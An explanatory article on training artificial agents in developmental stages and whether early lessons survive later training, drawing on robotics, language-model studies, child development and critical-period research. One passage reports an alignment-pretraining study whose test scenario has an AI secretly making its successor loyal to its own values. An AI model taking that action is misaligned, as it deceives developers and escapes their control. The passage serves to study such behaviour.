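# Training artificial agents in developmental stages, and whether early constraints last

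## What is staged developmental training, and what counts as an early constraint persisting?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a shortcut to building a thinking machine. Engineers could write a program that simulates a child's mind rather than an adult's, then give it "an appropriate course of education". Researchers have since tried versions of this idea on robots, programs that learn by trial and error, and language models. Such methods are generally called staged developmental training. The trainer takes an agent through ordered phases, each building on the last, with a rule for moving from one to the next.

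Turing divided the making of a mind into its initial state, its education and its other experience. He hoped the initial state would be simple, and compared a child's brain to a new notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He described teaching the machine with a punishment signal, which makes the events just before it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal, which makes them more likely to. He noted that a teacher using only these signals can convey no more information than the total number of rewards and punishments, so the machine also needs a language for receiving orders. Turing taught one small child machine a few things, but judged his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

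He also said that processes a machine has learned do not produce completely certain results, because "if they did they could not be unlearnt". Anyone who relies on early lessons therefore has to ask how later experience will affect them.

### The parts of a stage

A stage restricts or teaches something, has a rule for ending, and leaves the agent with something to carry forward. The robot arm in Lee, Meng and Chao's *Developmental Learning for Autonomous Robots* (2007) shows all of these in a simple form. They modelled their work on the first three months of infancy and drew on the psychologist Jean Piaget's idea that competence grows in stages. The arm had two motorised joints, sensors for the joint angles and a touch sensor at the fingertip. At first the touch sensor was off. As the arm swept over a table, a program recorded each new position as a small circular patch, or field, on a map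 that linked sensor readings to motor commands. The program used a novelty score to choose movements, repeating whatever had produced a new sensation until repetition lowered the score. Objects on the table made no difference at this point, and the arm passed over them or pushed them out of range.

The touchless stage ended once the arm had stopped finding new fields, and the touch sensor then came on. In the run that Lee and colleagues plotted, the arm had found 54 fields on the boundary of its map by trial 100, about 85% of those possible. Two objects went onto the table at trial 106, and fields began to appear in the interior of the map where the fingertip met the objects. The arm now stopped at an object and touched it repeatedly. It did not have to relearn its own reach, because it could fill in the map from the touchless stage. Lee and colleagues applied a similar rule to the resolution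 of the map: the system began with large fields and switched to finer ones at trials 34 and 68, each time after it had visited all the fields at the coarser scale. *Staged Competence Learning in Developmental Robotics* (2007) calls this kind of cycle Lift-Constraint, Act, Saturate.

Stages can overlap. In *DREAM Architecture* (2020), a design for robots that keep acquiring new skills, each stage is necessary for the next, but an earlier stage can continue or restart after the next has begun. *Rethinking Continual Learning for Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2019) calls it difficult to find a well-defined set of stages that improves learning overall when the surroundings change a lot.

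### Three things called a constraint

Researchers use "constraint" for things that have little in common beyond coming early or restricting the agent. The arm's missing sense of touch was a **temporary limit**, a restriction on senses, movement, memory or data that the trainer means to lift later. Software agents can have temporary limits too. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work by Arditi and colleagues, who gradually widened what an agent could observe during training.

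A **lasting constraint** is a rule, value or safety limit that the agent learns early and that the trainer intends to last through all later learning. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tried to instil one in small language models. They used harmful web passages that an AI system had rewritten to explain the danger, and turned the most harmful material into requests paired with refusals. The models met this text during their first and longest phase of training, well before they learned to act as assistants.

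An **externally enforced rule** is one that the agent does not learn. Turing drew a similar distinction between imperatives expressed within a system and the rules of the system itself. A speed limiter wired into a robot's motors is an externally enforced rule, and SafeBeam, a filter that Sam and colleagues tested, is partly one. Their training text had a special marker scattered through its harmful passages, so the model learned to predict the marker in harmful text. When the model later generates text, a search procedure keeps several candidate continuations and drops any after which the model predicts that the marker is likely to come next. Further training cannot alter the dropping rule, which is ordinary code, but it can alter the model's predictions, on which the rule depends.

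These differences determine what counts as a good result. If the robot arm had kept shoving objects aside after its touch sensor came on, the training would have failed, because the temporary limit would still have affected the arm's behavior when it was no longer needed. Lee and colleagues did want the map to last. A lasting constraint works only if the rule itself persists, and whether it can persist depends on how networks learn.

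### How later training acts on earlier learning

A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, its weights, with a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training begins by measuring how wrong the output is, as a single number called the loss. The gradient gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. One training step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

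new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate scales how much each training step changes a network's weights. If a weight is 2.0 and its gradient is 3, a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weight to 1.7, while a rate of 0.01 changes it only to 1.97. A high learning rate therefore lets new data change the network quickly. Trainers often lower the rate towards the end of a phase.

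Nothing in the formula protects what the network learned before. Training on new data changes the same weights that produce the old behaviour, which can cause a sharp loss of earlier learning that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An early lesson survives if later gradients happen to leave it intact or if the trainer acts to preserve it.

Reinforcement learning follows Turing's scheme of rewards and punishments more closely. The agent acts and receives a number called a reward. Training then adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that actions leading to more total reward become more likely. The agent's own behaviour determines much of its later training data. Suppose a robot has learned to avoid stairs. As long as it avoids them, it gets no experience of stairs that could weaken this habit. If it tries the stairs once by chance and earns a large reward, the next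 training steps tend to weaken the habit.

Language models go through a standard sequence of phases:

- **Pretraining** is the first and longest. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text.
- **Midtraining** is the last part of pretraining, with selected data and usually a falling learning rate.
- **Post-training** turns the text predictor into an assistant. The trainer fine-tunes it on example conversations, then uses preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, to make the better answers likelier.

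In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tracked the effect of early training data through this sequence. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then reset the learning rate and trained them on 50 billion more tokens in midtraining. For one model, about 1% of the data in both phases was synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high. A control model was trained on none of these documents. Both models then had the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

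The test consisted of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or take the misaligned action of secretly making it loyal to the AI's own values. Before post-training, the control chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. After post-training, the figures were 34% and 9%. The later tests added an instruction to behave well, so the control's fall from 45% to 34% combines the effects of post-training and the instruction. The 25-point gap between the two models after post-training is a fair comparison because both had the instruction, and a lasting gap is the result Tice and colleagues hoped for.

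### Measuring persistence

Persistence is how much of an early effect remains after a stated amount and kind of later training. This later training is called the adaptive phase, and in it the agent learns from new data, rewards or its own experience. The definition includes the amount and kind of training because an agent that still follows a rule after brief training on arithmetic may stop following it after longer training on arithmetic, or after brief training that rewards breaking the rule.

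Measuring the effect of an early phase requires a control agent that skips the phase and is otherwise as similar as possible. Both agents also need the same total amount of training, or the staged agent may do better simply because it trained for longer. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), a study of robot control, gives both schedules 30,000 updates on the same demonstrations. The direct schedule uses all of them for joint training, while the staged one uses the first 3,000 to adapt a video model and the remaining 27,000 for joint training.

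The choice of control also determines what an experiment can measure. Tice and colleagues' control never saw the extra documents, so the comparison measures the effect of including them at all. Testing whether early exposure matters requires a data-matched comparison, in which every agent sees the same material and only the timing differs. This is hard to arrange. Sam and colleagues kept their data sources fixed and started the safety material after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, but a model that starts later also sees less of it.

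Even with a sound control, there are two ways to measure how much of an early constraint remains. In an invented example, an agent that had an early phase of rule training follows the rule in 90% of test cases, and a control without that phase follows it in 50%. After both go through the same adaptive phase, the agent follows the rule in 60% of cases and the control in 45%.

The *level retained* is the agent's later score divided by its earlier score, which is 60/90, or 67%. The *advantage retained* is the agent's later lead over the control divided by its earlier lead. The lead fell from 90 − 50 = 40 points to 60 − 45 = 15, so the advantage retained is 15/40, or 38%.

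The level retained matters most to someone about to use the agent, who needs to know how far its conduct has slipped. It doesn't show that the agent is safe, since an agent at 67% on this measure still breaks the rule in 40% of cases. The advantage retained measures how much the early phase still affects the agent's conduct. If only the control's later score changes, the advantage retained changes but the level retained stays the same.

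| Invented case | Agent with early phase | Control | Level retained | Advantage retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% → 60% | 50% → 45% | 67% | 38% |
| Control improves | 90% → 60% | 50% → 60% | 67% | 0% |
| Control gets much worse | 90% → 60% | 50% → 20% | 67% | 100% |

When the control improves to 60%, the agent still follows the rule fairly often, but the adaptive phase alone would have produced the same result. In the last row, the agent's rule-following has fallen by the same amount, but the early phase still adds as many percentage points as before. These cases look the same in a study that reports only how often the agent follows the rule.

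Education researchers have faced the same problem when studying children. Hulme, West and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements*, followed up pupils who had taken a 20-week language course at the age of four or five. Among those they could still test, the average score at the end of the course was 47.4 out of 79, against 43.7 for the control group. Two years later, on a slightly different version of the test with 77 items, the averages were 57.0 and 55.9. Both groups had improved, but the control group had improved faster, so the lead in raw points shrank. After adjusting for differences at the start, Hulme and colleagues still found an advantage of 0.22 standard deviations. They use "fade-out" to mean a shrinking of this kind of effect, which can happen without any child forgetting anything.

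*Timing Matters* reports a related measure, the conditional persistence rate, from a broad analysis of programmes for children. This rate is the part of the later effect that stems from the effect at the end of the programme. It was 45% after six to twelve months and 18% after one to two years. The measure is similar to the advantage retained but is calculated differently.

To test whether a temporary limit has a lasting effect, the trainer removes it and compares the agent with a control that never had it. Any shortfall that remains after further training is the lasting effect, and the trainer wants it to reach zero. Percentages can mislead when the original difference was small. If the early phase raised the score by only two points, a chance change of one point shifts the advantage retained by 50 percentage points.

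## What do children and animals show about stages and early experience?

Lee and colleagues took the stages of their robot arm from Piaget's account of infancy, which psychologists have since revised a good deal. Piaget held that all children go through the same stages in the same order, and that a child who reaches a new stage thinks in a new way, as well as knowing more. According to *Stages in Theory and Experiment*, he began with three stages, but by 1936, after closely observing his own children, he had replaced the first with a stage of practical intelligence that lasts about a year and a half. In this sensorimotor stage, infants learn by looking, grasping and moving about. The classic version has four stages and ends with abstract reasoning in adolescence.

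Children change in ways that look like stages. Noba's *Cognitive Development in Childhood* describes an experiment in which children met a cat named Maynard before the psychologist Rheta DeVries put a mask of a fierce dog on his head. Most three-year-olds then said that Maynard was a dog, with a dog's bones and stomach. Six-year-olds had no doubt that he was still a cat. *Mapping Mind-Brain Development* reports that researchers using different tasks and methods have also found major changes at around the ages of 2, 7 and 11.

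### Old strategies stay in use

The main correction to Piaget came from the psychologist Robert Siegler, who studied how children's methods vary from one attempt at a problem to the next. Macmillan's *The overlapping-waves model* summarizes his theory that a child of any age uses several strategies, relies more on the advanced ones with experience, and sometimes discovers a new one. Science News' *Learning in Waves* reports Siegler's view that the apparent step-by-step progression through stages is a statistical illusion.

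Gradual change could look like a sudden change between stages because of how researchers summarize it. Suppose that five-year-olds solve 70% of small sums by counting on their fingers and 30% from memory, and that these shares gradually reverse by age seven. A researcher who records only the most common strategy at each age will report a sudden change from counting to memory, even though no child changed suddenly. *Beyond Structure and Change* (2026) makes the related point that a pattern researchers find across many children need not be the pattern of change within each child.

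Adults keep some of their old strategies too. *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain* points out that older children and adults still make systematic errors on very simple logic problems, because a quick intuition comes to them before the logical method does. They avoid the error when they suppress the intuition. On this account, part of growing up is learning to hold back earlier ways of thinking that remain available.

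Children don't follow Piaget's stages as a strict timetable, so a trainer who imposes one isn't copying how children develop. A design with overlapping stages, such as DREAM, is closer to what Siegler saw. He also found that children who came up with several strategies, even wrong ones, often learned more than children who came up with only one or two correct ones. This is a reason to be cautious about early training phases that leave the learner very little to try.

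### Does a small memory help?

In 1990, the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that one of the limits of young children is useful, whereas Piaget had treated those limits as something to outgrow. She started from the finding that people who are first exposed to a language later in life end up less proficient in it. Their final proficiency falls roughly in a straight line with age of first exposure through childhood, then levels off in adulthood. *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?* notes that her evidence included data from deaf adults who had learned American Sign Language. Deaf people are informative because many of them are exposed to their first full language late.

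Newport considered two explanations. A special ability to learn language might fade with age, or the growth of other mental abilities might interfere with learning it. She developed the second in more detail, and it became known as the "less is more" hypothesis. *Can Chunk Size Differences Explain Developmental Changes in Lexical Learning?* explains that a child, whose working memory is small, takes in only part of each utterance and so finds the smallest building blocks of the language, while an adult memorises larger, misleading chunks.

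A smaller memory could help a learner by leaving fewer wrong pairings of form and meaning to rule out. Suppose a sign has three parts, such as a handshape, a path and a speed, and the scene it describes has three features. A learner who takes in everything can match seven combinations of parts with seven combinations of features, which gives 49 possible pairings. A learner who retains only two parts and two features has three combinations of each, or nine possible pairings. The learner can identify the right pairings because they keep recurring over many examples.

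The evidence for the mechanism is weak. In *More is more in language learning*, Patricia Brooks and Vera Kempe reviewed the research and found little or no evidence that limited capacity helps, and ample evidence that greater capacity goes with better language learning. *Developmental changes in brain activation during novel grammar learning in 8-25-year-olds* presents brain scans as broadly consistent with Newport's idea, because younger learners showed limited activity in areas related to working memory and syntax. But the scans can't show whether this limited activity helped them learn.

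*The Effects of Cognitive Fatigue and Articulatory Suppression on Statistical Language Learning* (2026) lists other explanations for the advantage of starting a language early: greater brain plasticity, more years of exposure, a stronger wish to fit in with other children, and less interference from a first language. Researchers still disagree about whether the ability to learn a language drops sharply at some age or declines steadily.

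Newport's hypothesis concerns a limit inside the learner. A teacher can also limit the input by starting with short or simple sentences, which *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?* treats as a separate idea called "starting small". A trainer can apply either limit to a neural network without the other, by shrinking its memory or simplifying its data.

### How a critical period closes

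The strongest evidence that timing matters comes from experiments on kittens' vision. In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens shut for at least a month, then recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. More than 98% of these neurons no longer responded to the eye that had been shut, according to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*. *Brief localised monocular deprivation in adults alters binocular rivalry predominance retinotopically* recounts that this shift toward the other eye lasted indefinitely, even though both eyes now received the same input, and that a full year of closure produced no such shift in an adult cat. *Against cortical reorganisation*, a critical rereading of these experiments, more cautiously describes the adult cat as far less affected.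 Kittens are most vulnerable at four to five weeks of age, and the effect becomes negligible at some point between four and eight months, according to *Fast Recovery of the Amblyopic Eye Acuity of Kittens*.

Hubel and Wiesel also tried closing both eyes from birth. This changed the cortex less than closing one eye did, and more than half of the neurons still responded to both eyes. When they covered the eyes alternately, so that the two never worked together, nearly every neuron came to respond to only one eye. They concluded that the eyes compete for neurons. The damage from closing one eye came largely from the other eye's activity, not just from the lack of input.

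Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, distinguish critical periods, in which experience makes permanent changes, from longer sensitive periods, in which its effects are strong but reversible. They also object to measuring which eye drives a neuron most strongly, as much of this research does. This measure is a poor guide to what an animal can see, since a neuron dominated by one eye can still compare the images from both eyes normally to judge depth. Researchers who relied on it concluded that vision has little effect on the cortex for about a week after the eyes open. Gorzek and Trachtenberg argue that the cortex learns from vision as soon as the eyes open, and that a critical period is distinctive only because it ends and leaves its results fixed.

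Experience helps end the critical period. As an animal gains visual experience, the connections that carry visual signals into the cortex lose a type of receptor they need to change. Other connections stay plastic, so the animal can keep learning by building on the fixed ones.

But the adult brain also actively limits plasticity. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* lists several molecules and structures that do this, including the Nogo receptor, a molecule linked to the fatty coating of nerve fibres, and Lynx1, a protein that affects the balance between excitation and inhibition. The best known are perineuronal nets, meshes of protein and sugar that form around certain neurons. Carulli and Verhaagen (2021) report in *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation* that disrupting these nets in adult animals restores plasticity like that of the critical period. Gorzek and Trachtenberg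 describe a similar result, in which removing the Nogo receptor from one layer of the visual cortex is enough to keep an adult's plasticity at a juvenile level.

Researchers can move the start of the window as well. In mice it normally runs from about day 20 to day 32 after birth. *Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience shapes neural circuits* describes how Michela Fagiolini and Takao Hensch made it start earlier by increasing inhibition in the cortex, and kept it from opening by deleting an enzyme that makes the main inhibitory chemical. Gorzek and Trachtenberg doubt that the early window was the normal process starting sooner, because mice with artificially raised inhibition fail to develop some of the usual neurons that combine the two eyes' signals. They think inhibition mainly consolidates what the cortex has learned.

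An enzyme that dissolves the nets can reopen a critical period without adding any learning, so the period can't have closed only because the cortex had learned so much. Closure is partly a regulated state. The early effects are therefore permanent only while the brakes stay on, and releasing the brakes can expose those effects to change again.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns vision, but one line of research on rats concerns fear. A rat that has learned to fear a signal paired with a shock can lose the fear if the signal keeps coming without the shock. In adults the fear tends to come back, but in infants the loss is more lasting, as though the training had erased the memory. *From Resilience to Vulnerability* reports that this change with age coincides with the appearance of perineuronal nets in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, and that dissolving the nets in adults restores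 the infant pattern. Early learning therefore does not always last, and it may be easier to change while the brain is still highly plastic.

### Children who gained sight or a family late

Researchers can't ethically deprive children of sight, but they can study children born blind with conditions that surgeons can treat. Project Prakash, led by Pawan Sinha, finds such children in India, arranges treatment, and follows them as they learn to see. *Restoring Vision through “Project Prakash”* reports that the project had screened over 40,000 children and given surgery to more than 400. Samples in individual studies can be tiny. One experiment in *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* tested five patients aged 7 to 20, four of them both before surgery and a month after it.

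Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *From Degraded Inputs to Robust Sensory Cognition*, report that children who gained sight late have many intact visual abilities despite years of blindness, but have specific difficulties with generalising and with combining information across a wide area. Newborns see only a blurred world, whereas these children's first view was comparatively sharp. Vogelsang and colleagues suggest that missing the blurred phase caused the difficulties, because blur could push a young visual system to use the overall shape of things before fine detail.

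The children missed the blurry phase, but they also missed years of ordinary vision, and either could explain their difficulties. Vogelsang and colleagues therefore support their case with simulations in neural networks, where a trainer can remove the blur without changing anything else.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project has a stronger design because researchers assigned children to the intervention at random. In 2001, they recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months (22 months on average) from six institutions in Bucharest. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers drew names from a hat to decide which 68 children would move to trained foster families and which 68 would stay in institutional care. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports no significant differences between the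 two groups at the start in age, developmental scores, height, weight or head size. Another 72 children who had always lived with their own families served as a comparison.

Foster care only partly reversed the effects of institutional care. At about four and a half, the fostered children had improved on cognitive tests but still scored significantly below children who had never lived in an institution, according to *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?*. Some benefits lasted into adolescence, including lower irritability. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* reports a more normal pattern of electrical brain activity at the 12-year follow-up.

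The later results are harder to interpret. The researchers had decided not to interfere with any child's placement, so many children in the institutional group later moved to adoptive, foster or biological families, and some fostered children moved too. By adolescence, the trial was partly comparing children who had joined a family early with those who had joined one later. If the gap between the groups shrank, it could be because the institutional group improved, as in the invented cases of the previous section. The researchers also lost touch with some participants, and *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* includes 89 of the original 136 at about age 18. An outside review, *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, rated each of six reports from the trial as raising some concerns about bias.

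The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The fostered children entered family life earlier, but they also had more of it. Researchers could not ethically arrange for two groups to have the same amount of family life, starting at different ages. They can compare children who joined foster families at younger and older ages, but they didn't assign those ages at random.

### The language that adoptees lost

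International adoption is close to a natural experiment on whether the effects of early experience last. A child hears one language for months or years, switches to another almost overnight, and forgets the first. The child then has a decade or more to adapt to the new language.

In *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults*, Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues (2003) tested adults from Korea whom French families had adopted in childhood. They spoke fluent French, had no conscious memory of Korean, and seemed to have lost the language completely. They did no better on tests of Korean than French people who had never been exposed to it, and brain scans taken while they listened to Korean sentences were much the same as the French group's.

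Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014) came to the opposite conclusion in *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*. They studied children adopted from China at an average age of 12.8 months, who then heard only French for an average of 12.6 years. Including comparison groups, the study had 48 participants, all girls aged 9 to 17, according to McGill University's *Study has far-reaching implications for unconscious role of infant experiences*. The girls had to tell apart Chinese tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish one word from another. In the adoptees, as in girls who spoke both Chinese and French, the task activated a language area on the left side of the brain, so the adoptees' brains still processed pitch as part of language. Girls who had only ever known French used an area on the right instead.

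Both results can be right because the tests measured different things. Pallier and colleagues looked for knowledge of words and sentences, while Pierce and colleagues looked for sensitivity to one feature of sound, which an infant picks up before learning to talk. The studies also differed in the birth language and in the participants' ages, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

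Better evidence comes from one study that found both kinds of result in the same people. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017) compared 29 Dutch speakers adopted from Korea, most of whom had left about 30 years earlier, with 29 matched Dutch controls. On a test of Korean childhood words, the adoptees scored 46% and the controls 48%. Before training, the groups were also equally poor at telling apart three Korean consonants that all resemble "t". Both groups then practised recognising the consonants in 13 sessions over 10 to 12 days, and the adoptees improved faster. The adoptees also improved more at pronouncing the consonants, which neither group had been trained to do. The 14 adoptees who had left Korea before they were six months old gained as much as those who had left after the age of 17 months.

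The adoptees' advantage was greatest between the start and the midpoint of training. In an earlier study that Choi and colleagues mention, adoptees who had been learning Korean for about two years did no better than their classmates. A test given before relearning starts, or long after, can miss a trace that is clear in the first few days.

Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021), in *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, played sounds to 19 young adults adopted from China to Sweden while they watched a silent film. The adoptees' automatic brain response to an unexpected sound was stronger for a Chinese tone than for a Swedish vowel, as it was in native Chinese speakers but not in native Swedes. The difference in adoptees only just reached statistical significance, and some of them had visited China or had a few Chinese lessons as children. Their brain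 waves also contained an extra component that Norrman and colleagues interpret as inhibition. If this interpretation is right, the adoptees' brains were suppressing the Chinese sound categories rather than overwriting them.

Early experience can also affect how a person does a task without affecting how well they do it. In *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language*, Pierce, Chen and colleagues (2015) gave children a memory task with French speech sounds. Children adopted from China before age three did as well as those who had only ever spoken French, but they also used brain regions involved in cognitive control.

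### Three hypotheses for machines

The research on children and animals suggests three things about artificial learners, and evidence for one does not count as evidence for the others.

- **Order matters.** Two learners that see the same material in a different order should end up with different abilities. The human support comes from language and vision, and it is the weakest of the three, since Newport's mechanism has little evidence behind it and the late-sighted children missed much more than blur.
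- **Windows close.** The same experience should have less effect after a certain point, and its early effects should be hard to reverse. The animal evidence for this is strong, but most of it concerns perception. It also suggests a further test: whether changing a setting that controls plasticity, such as the learning rate, can reopen a window in a network.
- **Early traces can survive without visible behaviour.** A network that no longer shows an early skill should relearn it faster than a network that never had it. The human evidence is good, but it concerns the sounds of language.

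Under the third hypothesis, a safety rule could survive later training in a hidden form that would not restrain the agent, just as the adoptees' hidden knowledge of Korean did not enable them to understand or speak it. A trainer might be able to restore the rule quickly. Harmful behaviour that later training appears to have removed could also survive in this form and be quick to restore.

None of these studies tested values. The Bucharest trial is the closest human study because it measured emotional outcomes such as irritability, but the foster families gave children care rather than training them to follow a particular rule. The rats learned to fear a signal, which is closer to a constraint, and the youngest rats lost that fear most completely. No researcher in these studies taught a child or an animal a principle early, rewarded breaking it for years, and then checked what remained.

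## How is a robot trained in developmental stages?

A roboticist can decide which senses a robot starts with, switch on another, and record what changes. Mark Lee's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales, which built the robot arm described earlier, turned this into a general method called Lift-Constraint, Act, Saturate. *Staged Competence Learning in Developmental Robotics* presents it as applicable to any robot and any level of control. The group took the idea of constraints from infancy, when a baby's immaturity limits what it has to deal with. For example, Lee and colleagues cite a report that an infant's field of view widens from 30 degrees at two weeks to 60 degrees at ten weeks.

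### The cycle as an algorithm

The designer first lists the restrictions that the robot could start with and plans an order for lifting them. Training then runs as a loop:

1. Start with nearly all the restrictions in place and with empty maps.
2. Make a movement. If nothing in the maps favours a particular one, use a preset reflex or a random movement.
3. Record the sensor reading where the movement ended, and link it to the motor command that led there.
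4. Give any new sensation a high novelty score, and lower the score each time the sensation recurs. Use the highest score on the map to choose the next movement.
5. Add up the scores across the whole map. If the robot is still finding new things, return to step 2.
6. If the total has levelled off, lift one restriction and return to step 2, keeping the maps.

The test in step 5 uses the whole map because familiarity with one spot is poor evidence of familiarity with the rest. An arm may have touched the same object twenty times while half the table remains unexplored. In *Growth of Motor Coordination in Early Robot Learning*, Lee and Meng also used such global measures to trigger when constraints were lifted.

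In the arm experiment, the preset reflex drove both motors at full strength, which swept the hand from a resting place at the side to the middle of the body. As this movement lost its novelty, the program added spontaneous movements, and the arm began to reach the edges of its range. Once the touch sensor was on and several objects lay on the table, the arm moved between them in a rough cycle, because each object regained some novelty while the arm moved among the others. Lee and colleagues note that observers of young infants report similar behaviour.

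A levelling-off shows that discovery has slowed, which can happen before the robot has learned everything it could. The arm had not yet found every field on its boundary when objects were first put on the table, and it found no more of them while the objects kept producing new sensations. Between about trials 300 and 400, when the objects no longer produced new sensations, the arm found a few more fields through spontaneous movements. Lifting the restriction early did little harm because the arm could still reach the edge of its range and find the fields it had missed. It would do more harm if it also took away the chance to practise the earlier skill.

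### Eye, arm, then both

The arm was paired with a motorised camera in a hand-and-eye system. *Staged development of robot motor coordination* (2005) describes the group's plan to control the growth of coordination in this system by lifting constraints one after another.

In one set of experiments, the group began with the camera alone. The program had to learn to centre any point in the camera's picture with a single movement, much as a person's gaze jumps to something at the edge of view. While the map was empty, the camera wandered, and one early attempt took 15 movements. A later attempt, which used neighbouring fields already mapped, took six. Single-movement attempts were absent from the first 18 moves, then quickly became more common until they replaced the other kinds. The group lifted no constraint during this time, so three distinct patterns of behaviour came from one learning process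 as the map filled up. The patterns also overlapped, like the strategies that Siegler saw in children.

The group then kept the camera off while the arm learned its own reach, and later switched on touch. In the last stage, the arm and camera worked together. Each already had a nearly complete map, so the program only had to learn the links between the camera's angles and the places the arm could reach. The system could then reach for an object it saw, or turn the camera towards an object the arm had touched.

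Psychologists had long believed that infants' first accurate reaching depends on vision. Lee and colleagues cite experiments by Rachel Clifton and others in which infants reached successfully in the dark, using their sense of where their limbs were. The robot arm also learned to direct its movements without the camera, which supports the view that vision need not come first. Mapping touch, however, requires some sense of the arm's position, because a fingertip sensor registers contact but not its location. The arm map therefore has to develop before touch or alongside it.

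The case for lifting constraints strictly in sequence is weaker. The hand-and-eye experiments show that one sequence works, but not whether another would work as well. The group later compared building maps in sequence with building them simultaneously, and concluded that a system doesn't need explicit triggers for lifting constraints and that stages of behaviour could emerge from its state as it learned.

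### Freezing and freeing joints

A designer can also restrict movement by locking some of the robot's degrees of freedom, which are the independent ways its body can move, such as bending an elbow. Lee's arm had only two, but a humanoid robot has many, and each one multiplies the number of possible postures. If each joint can take ten positions, two joints give 100 combinations and six give a million. Locking four of the six brings the number back to 100.

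The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein proposed that people do something like this when they learn a skill, first freezing some joints (holding them stiff) and then freeing them as they improve. Human Kinetics' *Stages of learning new motor skills* gives the example of people learning to throw, who at first only bend and straighten the elbow and don't take a step. Once they can do the basic throw, they loosen other joints and the movement becomes more fluid.

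In *Adaptivity through alternate freeing and freezing of degrees of freedom*, Lungarella and Berthouze (2002) tested the idea on a small humanoid robot that learned to swing. They started from earlier evidence that a robot with fewer free joints explores its possible movements more efficiently, though it may not reach the best performance. With fewer free joints, the body settles into fewer stable patterns of movement, which can guide how it coordinates the joints that the trainer frees later. On this view, one pass from frozen to free should be enough, because the robot finds a workable swing while some joints are frozen and improves it once they are free.

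Lungarella and Berthouze found that when the surroundings disturbed the robot, freeing its joints once was not enough, and it had to alternate between freezing and freeing them. They compared this with observations of infants moving between skills. Berthouze and Lungarella returned to the problem in *Motor skill acquisition under environmental perturbations*, whose subtitle refers to the "necessity" of alternating. A likely reason is that a disturbance changes which movements work. With every joint free, the robot must then search the whole range of postures again, whereas refreezing some joints makes the search small enough to find a new starting point.

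This finding comes from one kind of robot and one task, but it suggests that a trainer may need to bring a limit back after lifting it. A robot that no longer needs a limit in calm conditions may need it again when conditions change. A trainer who has permanently removed the mechanism for freezing joints can't freeze them again.

Freezing and freeing can also arise without a schedule. *Proximodistal Exploration in Motor Learning as an Emergent Property of Optimization* (2017) reports simulations in which a program adapted its exploration while learning to reach with an arm. The program came to free the joints in order from the shoulder outwards, without being programmed to. The simulations included both human-like arms and arms with quite unnatural proportions, to test how the arm's structure affects this order.

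The shoulder might come first because turning it moves the hand farther than turning the wrist does. If a fingertip is 60 cm from the shoulder and 15 cm from the wrist, turning the shoulder by 10 degrees moves the fingertip about 10 cm, while turning the wrist by the same angle moves it less than 3 cm. A learner that concentrates on whatever improves its reach most will tend to vary the shoulder first and leave the wrist for fine adjustments. If so, infants who seem to freeze their joints may not be following a built-in timetable, and designers may not need to program one into a robot.

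### Letting progress set the pace

Novelty is an awkward guide in a noisy world. A screen of random static never shows the same picture twice, so a robot that seeks new sensations could watch it for ever and learn nothing. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner proposed in 2007 that a robot should instead seek learning progress, the rate at which its predictions improve. A simple form of the measure is:

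learning progress = average error a short while ago − average recent error

The robot predicts what each action will do, and its error is the difference between the prediction and the result. It averages the errors over a fixed number of attempts at each activity, because a single lucky guess would otherwise look like progress. An invented example shows how the measure ranks four activities:

| Activity | Earlier average error | Recent average error | Learning progress |
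|---|---|---|---|
| Waving an arm in empty space | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Pushing a ball | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Stacking two blocks | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Watching static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

A robot that seeks learning progress chooses the activity where its error is falling fastest, which at first is playing with the ball. If it sought the largest errors it would watch the static, and if it sought the smallest it would wave its arm. Once the robot has nearly mastered the ball and its error is falling by only 0.01 at a time, stacking becomes the better choice, and a second stage begins that nobody scheduled. The robot must also try the other activities now and then to notice when one becomes learnable.

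Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, place this kind of curiosity in an early period when the agent has no task to solve and learns for its own sake. They reason that such an agent should later adapt better to a wide range of problems. They also define an ideal exploration policy, which would produce the best model of the world using the least time, energy and movement. For most problems, this policy is impossible to find in practice, so engineers use approximations such as learning progress, which the robot can calculate from its own record of errors.

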